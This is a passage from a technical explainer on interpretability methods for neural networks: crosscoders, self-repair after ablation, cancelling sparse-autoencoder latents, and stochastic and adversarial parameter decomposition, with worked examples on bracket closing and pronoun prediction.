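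For the crosscoder on layer outputs, this case matches the earlier example of a concept that is always in layer 5 and only sometimes in layer 6, except that the layer-6 part now points in the opposite direction. Decoder norms do not depend on direction, so the same comparison of penalties applies. Only the concatenated norm would favour a single, always-active latent for the proposal and its rejection, and only if rejections are common enough.

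Patrawala and colleagues point out that a latent in a cross-layer transcoder could represent both a proposal and its correction. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used would encourage this, because extending a strongly active latent to a second layer adds very little to the penalty. But the latent's activation depends only on the residual stream at the layer where it starts. If the next layer uses attention to gather the context needed to reject the proposal, the first layer's latent may lack that information. The transcoder would then need a separate latent in the later layer, or would have to predict the rejection from the information available earlier.

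### Compensation after a component is removed

When researchers remove a component, components in later layers can also partly replace its effect, which is known as self-repair. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) summarises earlier findings that this recovery is incomplete and varies between prompts. A normalisation step near the output, which rescales whatever remains, explains at most 30% of the recovery.

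The same paper gives a clear example, an experiment that removed a signal that appears in the activations only when two influences on a model are combined, and then let the remaining layers run as usual. Those layers partly rebuilt the signal, in almost exactly its original direction (cosine similarity of about 0.99). The part they couldn't rebuild was closely related to the lasting effect on the output.

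An ablation measures a component's effect after later layers have compensated for its absence. If a component contributes 1 to an output and later layers replace 0.7 of that when it is missing, the measured effect is 0.3. A small measured effect can therefore mean that the component contributes little, or that the rest of the network can replace most of its contribution. Kramár and colleagues note this limitation of activation patching, and add that measuring only direct effects doesn't fully solve it because this misses components that act entirely through later ones.

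*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of what looks like self-repair after an intervention is opposition between components that already exists in the unmodified model. Part of its evidence comes from sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Jessica". Some attention heads promote the right name, and others act as counterweights by pushing against it. In this task, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule for how opposition varies with the strength of an intervention were counterweights.

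Signed attributions are most likely to mislead when one head consistently counteracts another. Suppose one head contributes 3 to the correct answer and a later one contributes −2. Separate components for the two heads would have a total absolute attribution of 5, while a merged component would have 1, so a penalty on attributions would favour merging them. That might be reasonable if the second head exists only to regulate the first, but the penalty would favour merging just as much if the heads were unrelated mechanisms that happened to have opposite effects on the answer.

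A backup head may contribute nothing until researchers remove the main head, in which case it has no contribution to cancel in the original run. To find it, researchers have to remove components together as well as individually.

### Latents that cancel within a layer

Learned components can also cancel each other even when nothing in the network cancels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces this to a few extremely large values that early MLPs write into the residual stream. Because of these values, 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied lies along a single direction.

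A latent can look extremely important only because it cancels part of another latent's contribution. One latent pointing in the dominant direction can reconstruct a vector of length 1 along it, and so can two latents that lean 60 degrees to opposite sides. With an activation of 1, each of the two contributes 0.5 along the dominant direction, and their sideways parts, 0.87 and −0.87, cancel. Removing one leaves a squared error of 1, the same as removing both, and three quarters of that error is sideways, where the original vector has no component. If the two latents lean by 80 degrees instead, each needs an activation of about 2.9, and removing one leaves a squared error of about 8.3.

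A limit on the number of active latents allows such a pair as long as the limit leaves room for an extra latent. A penalty on activation size discourages it, because the pair's activations total 2 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 80 degrees, while the single latent's activation is 1. In a crosscoder, both the summed and concatenated norms also discourage such pairs.

Delisle and Tan tested whether broken cancellation explains the damage from removing important latents. They took the 50 latents whose removal harmed the model most and removed only the sideways part of each, one latent at a time. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88% to 100% of the average harm from removing the whole latent. The share was lower in some other models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where it was 71%.

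They also measured the cancellation directly, by dividing the sum of the latents' squared sideways lengths by the squared length of their combined sideways part. A ratio of 1 means no cancellation overall. For latents unusually well aligned with the dominant direction, the ratio ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen. Random groups of the same number of latents had ratios just below 1.

Many different groups of latents can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well, so separate training runs end up with different groups. In five runs on GPT-2, an average of only 6.4% of the 50 most important latents had a close match in another run. Adding a small penalty on the size of activations raised this average to 94.9%. The average number of active latents fell only from 64 to 63.5, and the error outside the dominant direction hardly changed.

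This is strong evidence that the type of penalty causes the disagreement. Partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number rose from about 65 to 1,307 per run, so the penalty didn't simply replace every group with one well-aligned latent. The main change was that different runs now learned similar partly aligned latents. Agreement over the whole dictionary rose much less, from 46% to 57%.

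Another experiment supports the single-latent explanation more directly. When Delisle and Tan started training with one latent already pointing in the dominant direction, the typical number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to one, and agreement among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. The error outside the dominant direction increased somewhat, though.

The dominant direction also seems to explain why so few of the most important latents recurred between runs of the crosscoder on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. Removing that direction from each layer before training raised the share that recurred from about 3% to 93%, while removing a random direction made no difference. Removing the dominant direction also reduced the error in the rest of the activations by about a fifth.

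Cancellation was measured directly only between latents in autoencoders trained on a single layer. The same measurement isn't reported for the crosscoder, but any cancellation in its reconstruction must also happen within layer 12 or within layer 16, because the crosscoder reconstructs each layer separately. A decoder vector for layer 16 can't offset an error in layer 12. However, a latent shared by both layers has only one activation, so whatever offsets its contribution in one layer must also work in the other.

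If the network erased a feature between layers 12 and 16, the crosscoder would represent it with a latent whose decoder vector is substantial for layer 12 and near zero for layer 16. At a useful level of sparsity, the summed-norm crosscoder had only about two such latents. We might expect more if candidate features often appeared in layer 12 and vanished soon afterwards. But Patrawala and colleagues didn't look for corrections in Pythia models, and short-lived features may be too weak to survive the penalty.

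## Can ablation tests show which parts belong to one component?

Ablation tests can show which parts of a network matter on a particular input, but not which of those parts form one component. Current methods group parts in a separate step after training, merging those that often matter at the same time. Ablation tests can also miss parts that matter, because removing two parts that cancel each other out leaves the output unchanged and makes both look irrelevant.

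Suppose two pieces of a network's weights could affect some output. The table shows how the output changes when researchers remove each piece alone and both together. Its figures, like those in the section's other worked examples, are calculated from definitions and published formulas.

| How the two parts interact | Without the first | Without the second | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cancel (1 and −1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
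| They add up (1 and 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The second continues the first's work | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Distinguishing all four cases requires removing each part alone and then both together. Removing them only together misses parts whose effects cancel, while removing them only one at a time misses parts that back each other up. Even with all of these tests, two parts whose effects add up could still be halves of one computation or unrelated mechanisms that happen to change the output in the same direction. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the network also uses the two parts together on other inputs.

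### A stricter definition of "inactive"

To state their stricter definition of an inactive component formally, Braun and colleagues weaken the components gradually as $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$\kappa(x,t)=\sum_c \gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c,\qquad \gamma_c(x,0)=1,\qquad \gamma_c(x,1)=s_c(x)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the resulting weight vector, $P_c$ is a component, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the component is active on input $x$ and 0 if not. Each multiplier $\gamma_c$ can decrease at its own rate but can't increase. The output has to stay roughly the same at every point on every path the multipliers can take. A cancelling pair can't count as inactive under this rule, because some paths remove one part before the other, which changes the output.

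The rule also excludes the specialist networks from the discussion of cancellation. If $P'_1, \dots, P'_C$ are the weights of $C$ specialists unrelated to the original network $\theta^*$, the misleading components are

$$P_c = P'_c + \frac{1}{C}\left(\theta^* - \sum_{c'} P'_{c'}\right)$$

The components add up to $\theta^*$ exactly. With 1,000 specialists whose weight vectors are equally long and unrelated, the correction added to each specialist is about 3% as long as the specialist, so a single component still works much like its specialist. If an input needs only that specialist, removing the other 999 components together still gives the right output.

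Removing only half of the specialists leaves weights equal to half of $\theta^*$ plus half the difference between the remaining specialists and the removed ones. The second term is about 16 times as long as a single specialist's weights, so the output will almost certainly be wrong.

APD doesn't enforce this rule during training, because it tests only one combination, the one it has selected.

### Learning how far each piece can be ablated

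Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025, makes random ablation part of training. It splits each weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U_c^l \left(V_c^l\right)^\top$$

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, where it detects one direction, $V_c^l$, and writes another, $U_c^l$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, these two directions take only 3,840 numbers to describe.

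A small extra network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance on the current input, a number $g$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If $g$ is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances so that the masked network reproduces the original output.

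On its own, this would lead SPD to give every subcomponent an importance of 1, which protects all of them from ablation. A penalty prevents that:

$$\sum_l \sum_c \left|g_c^l(x)\right|^p$$

For the cancelling pair with contributions of 1 and −1, giving both parts an importance of 0 produces an average squared error of 1/6, because the two masks usually differ. Protecting only one part raises the average error to 1/3. Protecting both removes the error but adds a penalty of 2.

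The opposite is true of backups, where either part can do the whole job. Protecting one is enough, because the output is then correct whatever happens to the other. The penalty is 1, and the definition doesn't determine which of the two parts is "important". A part with low causal importance may therefore still do the job if another part fails.

### What a component that spans layers costs

The importance penalty is summed over matrices, so a mechanism with one subcomponent in each of four matrices has a penalty of 4 on every input where it is needed. A crosscoder with a limit on active latents could reduce the four parts to one by sharing a latent. SPD cannot do this because no subcomponent can cover two matrices. Training therefore neither favors nor discourages spanning layers. The summed-norm penalty is similarly neutral for parts that always occur together, but a crosscoder could still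 learn the shared version.

Splitting a subcomponent within its own matrix raises the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if SPD divides a necessary subcomponent into two, the network needs both pieces, so each has an importance of about 1. In a crosscoder with a norm penalty, each half could have half the activation, and their combined penalty would be no higher than the original's.

As in APD, a computation divided between two MLPs has a higher penalty than the same computation in one, at least 4 instead of 2. Training can reduce a part's importance to zero if the drop in penalty outweighs the added error. A part with an importance of 1 has the same penalty whether it contributes a lot or a little, so the weakest parts are likely to reach zero first. A mechanism with a strong part in one layer and weak parts elsewhere could therefore look layer-specific, much as it can under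 a summed-norm penalty.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in the two-layer toy network that APD had decomposed, and in a deeper version that was too difficult for APD. But Bushnaq and colleagues already knew which subcomponents belonged together in these networks. The results show that SPD can find the pieces of a mechanism that spans layers, but they don't show that an automatic method can group those pieces.

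### Why random masks aren't enough

Ablating subcomponents at random rarely tests the worst combination. Suppose a network has 10,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents, half of which raise an output by 0.01 each while the other half lower it by 0.01. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, but removing every subcomponent that lowers the output raises it by 50.

SPD's successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains against an adversary as well as random masks. The adversary uses gradients to search for the masks that most disrupt the output, within the limits set by the causal importances. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this training, an adversary could make the decomposed network perform worse than random guessing.

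They also describe a simpler counterexample than the specialist networks. It has one component for every input in a dataset, which produces the right output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component makes the sum match the original weights. This decomposition is effectively a lookup table, but it passes any test that removes all the unimportant components at once. It should fail a test that leaves some of them in place, because components made for other inputs would interfere.

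Passing the stricter test would also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one input and a second set explains its output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. Without that property, separate explanations of bracket closing and pronoun prediction might not fit into one account of the model.

VPD has a second new penalty, which grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. It is meant to separate unrelated computations that happen to share a rank-one piece. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, one subcomponent that matters on half of the tokens has a frequency penalty about 8% higher than the combined penalty for two that each matter on a quarter. The penalty discourages mixing within a matrix but has no bearing on whether pieces in different layers belong together.

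Some evidence suggests that the stricter test prevents needless splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed roughly constant, while transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. A second comparison is less convincing. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents in a pair of per-layer transcoders. But some subcomponents may have lacked multiple matches because they had no match at all. VPD's write directions match poorly even between runs of the same size, with an average best similarity of 0.48, just below the cut-off of 0.5 for a match.

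### How much robustness is enough

The four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents. An average of 205 mattered at each token, or eight to nine per matrix. When only the subcomponents with nonzero importance were run, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training compute.

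To test robustness, they gave the adversary increasing numbers of steps and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities are identical:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the adversary can therefore make the model much worse than uniform guessing, using only subcomponents to which VPD assigns low importance. By the strict definition, many of those importance values must be wrong.

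But the strict definition may be too demanding. A network in superposition can store more computations than it has neurons, and the computations it isn't using still add a little noise. Normally this noise averages out, but an adversary could keep everything that pushes the output up and remove everything that pushes it down, as in the example with 10,000 subcomponents. That would break the network without revealing any mechanism that the decomposition had missed.

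VPD's evaluation limits this by making the adversary use the same ablations on every input in a batch. Noise differs between inputs, so a combination of ablations that exploits it on one input should usually fail on another, while a real flaw in the decomposition would affect many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the ablations researchers might realistically want to make. For instance, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology is unlikely to choose ablations that happen to exploit the noise in an unrelated sentence.

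That is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it doesn't specify a number of steps at which a decomposition passes. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they have no fully satisfying answer, and they think much higher robustness is achievable.

### Grouping subcomponents across layers

After training, VPD can group subcomponents into components by minimising a description length much like APD's:

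$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group matters whenever any of its members has an importance above 0.01. As before, the first term favours merging and the second discourages it.

The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step it calculates how each possible merger would change the description length, then picks one at random, mostly from the best five or so. The randomness is meant to stop it from settling too early on a poor grouping. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further mergers stopped shortening the description.

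Two equally common subcomponents merge at the threshold already derived for APD. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 5$, they merge if one matters on more than about 43% of the tokens where the other does.

Layers matter less in this step than they did in APD, which could merge two pieces of the same matrix without increasing the penalty if they detected or wrote the same direction. VPD's grouping makes no such exception and adds up the subcomponents, so the threshold for merging two pieces is the same whether they are in different layers or in one matrix.

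Merging two parts that cancel each other out also no longer has a special advantage. Each part has an importance of 1 before grouping starts, so the merged group still counts as important, even if removing the whole group would change nothing. Merging them saves one label, as it would for any pair that always occurs together.

That could change if researchers made grouping part of training, which Bushnaq and colleagues suggest as a way to shorten descriptions. They note that testing two subcomponents separately is stricter than testing them as one component, where a single mask applies to both. If the two cancel exactly, a single mask weakens both equally, so the output never changes. The merged component's importance could then fall to zero, which would reduce the penalty from 2 to 0, as merging can with APD's signed attributions.

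### A component for left angle brackets

The grouping did find a component that spans layers in the language model. On the prompt `< u , v >`, the model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with probability 0.547. To do so, it has to carry information about the opening bracket forward through its attention layers. An attention layer's value matrix determines what information the layer collects from a token, and its output matrix writes that information at a later token.

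Bushnaq and colleagues found a component with one subcomponent in the value matrix of layer 1 and two in that of layer 2 (layers are numbered 0 to 3). All three matter mainly on left angle brackets, including variants such as `</`. The method was given no information that these subcomponents were related, and they come from an ordinary language model rather than a toy network with a known answer.

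But the grouping depends only on how often subcomponents matter at the same token, so it is better evidence that the three pieces share a trigger than that they form a single mechanism. All three respond to the same symbol, so they would tend to matter together even if the two layers used the information for different purposes.

The same limitation can make the method leave out parts that belong to a component. The output subcomponents that deliver the bracket information matter at later tokens such as "v", so the method has little basis for grouping them with the value subcomponents that collect it. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar example, in which the parts of an attention mechanism that search for a token and the parts that mark it as relevant may never matter at the same position.

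Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used grouping, because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret, and they didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. We therefore can't infer from the bracket component how common such components are. Grouping also made the results only slightly more reproducible. The average best similarity between training runs was 0.32 for grouped components and 0.28 for the rank-one pieces. They are unsure how much reproducibility matters here, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

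### Removing two bracket-closing parts

The two subcomponents that contribute most directly to the closing bracket are in the MLP output matrices of layers 2 and 3. Removing them from the original model had these effects:

| Removed | Probability of ">" | Odds of ">" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 1.21 |
| Layer 3 subcomponent | 0.158 | 0.19 |
| Layer 2 subcomponent | 0.243 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | 0.048 |

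Without them, the model shifted probability to other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis. It still seemed to detect that something needed closing, but not which kind of bracket.

Single and joint effects are easier to compare using odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability). Removing the layer 3 subcomponent divides the odds by 6.4, and removing the layer 2 subcomponent divides them by 3.8. Removing both divides the odds by 25, close to the factor of about 24 that independent effects would give.

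This matches the second row of the table at the start of the section, where the effects of two parts add up. If the two were backups for each other, removing both would have done far more damage than the two single removals combined. If one worked only through the other, removing both would have done little more damage than removing one. The result is slightly surprising, because attributions suggest that the layer 2 subcomponent also feeds into layer 3's MLP. That indirect route may be weak, or other effects may offset it.

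Still, one prompt doesn't settle whether the subcomponents form one component. A single computation divided between two layers would give the same result as two separate mechanisms that both favour angle brackets. The two cases would differ only on inputs that need one mechanism without the other.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

For individual predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and relearn their importances, looking for the smallest set that preserves the prediction. The answer depends heavily on the ablation test. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for a sufficient set with and without an adversary:

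| Set of subcomponents | Importances used as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without an adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The smaller set gives a clear, appealing explanation. Four of its six subcomponents carry information about the princess's gender from layer 0 to layer 3, where attention moves it to the next token. The other two, in layer 2, respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". At least one of them also matters in the full model, since removing the layer 3 output subcomponent makes "his" the most likely word.

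The explanation is still badly incomplete. The probability of "her" rises above the original 0.586 because the small set leaves out computations that favour other words, along with those that normally suppress those words. Their opposing effects don't matter when both are absent, but the adversary can restore the computations that favour other words without the ones that suppress them. The probability of "her" then falls almost to zero. This is the problem of cancelling parts again, with many subcomponents on each side.

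A search with random masks but no adversary didn't solve the problem. It produced a set of 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

The larger set probably isn't complete either, since an adversary with only four steps still reduced the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The set also doesn't reproduce the original model's uncertainty, because it makes "her" virtually certain when the importances serve as masks. The figure of 150 is better treated as the number needed to withstand a weak adversary than as the size of the mechanism.

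The choice of test can also change which layers appear to be involved. For the bracket prompt, the search with an adversary found 158 subcomponents and the search without one found 14. The main path through the smaller set goes from layer 0 to layer 2. But removing the larger set's layer 1 attention output subcomponents at "v" from the original model reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015.

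Bushnaq and colleagues then removed those layer 1 subcomponents from the larger set. The probability stayed at about 1 with the importances as masks but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks. The weaker test, which uses the importances, would therefore have suggested that the mechanism spans fewer layers than it does.

### Later attempts to connect parts

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that recovering a mechanism across layers requires grouping, and that parameter decomposition has so far scaled to models of about 100 million parameters. Starting with larger pieces can reduce the need for grouping. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models (2025)*, which extends SPD to small transformers, describes an alternative by Chrisman and colleagues that reconstructs gradients instead of weights. The pieces in that method can have a rank higher than one, so a mechanism that needs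 several directions doesn't have to be split into rank-one pieces at the start.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, connect parts by what they pass to each other. Each of their components belongs to one matrix, detects a direction $v$ and writes a direction $u$. They score the link from component 1 to a later component 2 as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_2\, e_1\right]\,(u_1 \cdot v_2)$$

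where $e_1$ is how strongly the first component writes and $g_2$ indicates whether the second is active. The score is high if they are active together and the second detects what the first writes. Links that involve attention patterns need a separate formula.

In GPT-2 Small, they used these scores to trace how the model handles sentences like the earlier one about Michael and Jessica. Components in layers 3 and 5 that respond to repetition pass information to one in layer 8, which helps the model avoid predicting the repeated name. VPD's grouping could merge such components if they often mattered at the same token, but it wouldn't show which ones pass information to which.

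Link scores and grouping by shared importance are likely to miss different things. A link score should identify successive steps, including a layer that detects a feature and then erases it. But if two layers each do half of one computation in parallel, neither uses the other's output, so their link score could be close to zero even if the network always needs both. Grouping by shared importance would identify that case.

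Cao and colleagues also question whether VPD works on larger models. They compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In one test, they gave a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to identify the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, which is no better than chance.

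Part of the difference may come from how the methods are trained. VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final output, which can be a weak training signal for a matrix many layers earlier. Cao and colleagues instead train each decomposition to reproduce the output of its own matrix. Adding that objective to VPD improved it, but it still did worse than their method.

They left VPD's ablation losses out of their method because the losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components are therefore easier to interpret in larger models, but training does not require the output to be preserved when unused components are removed in arbitrary combinations.
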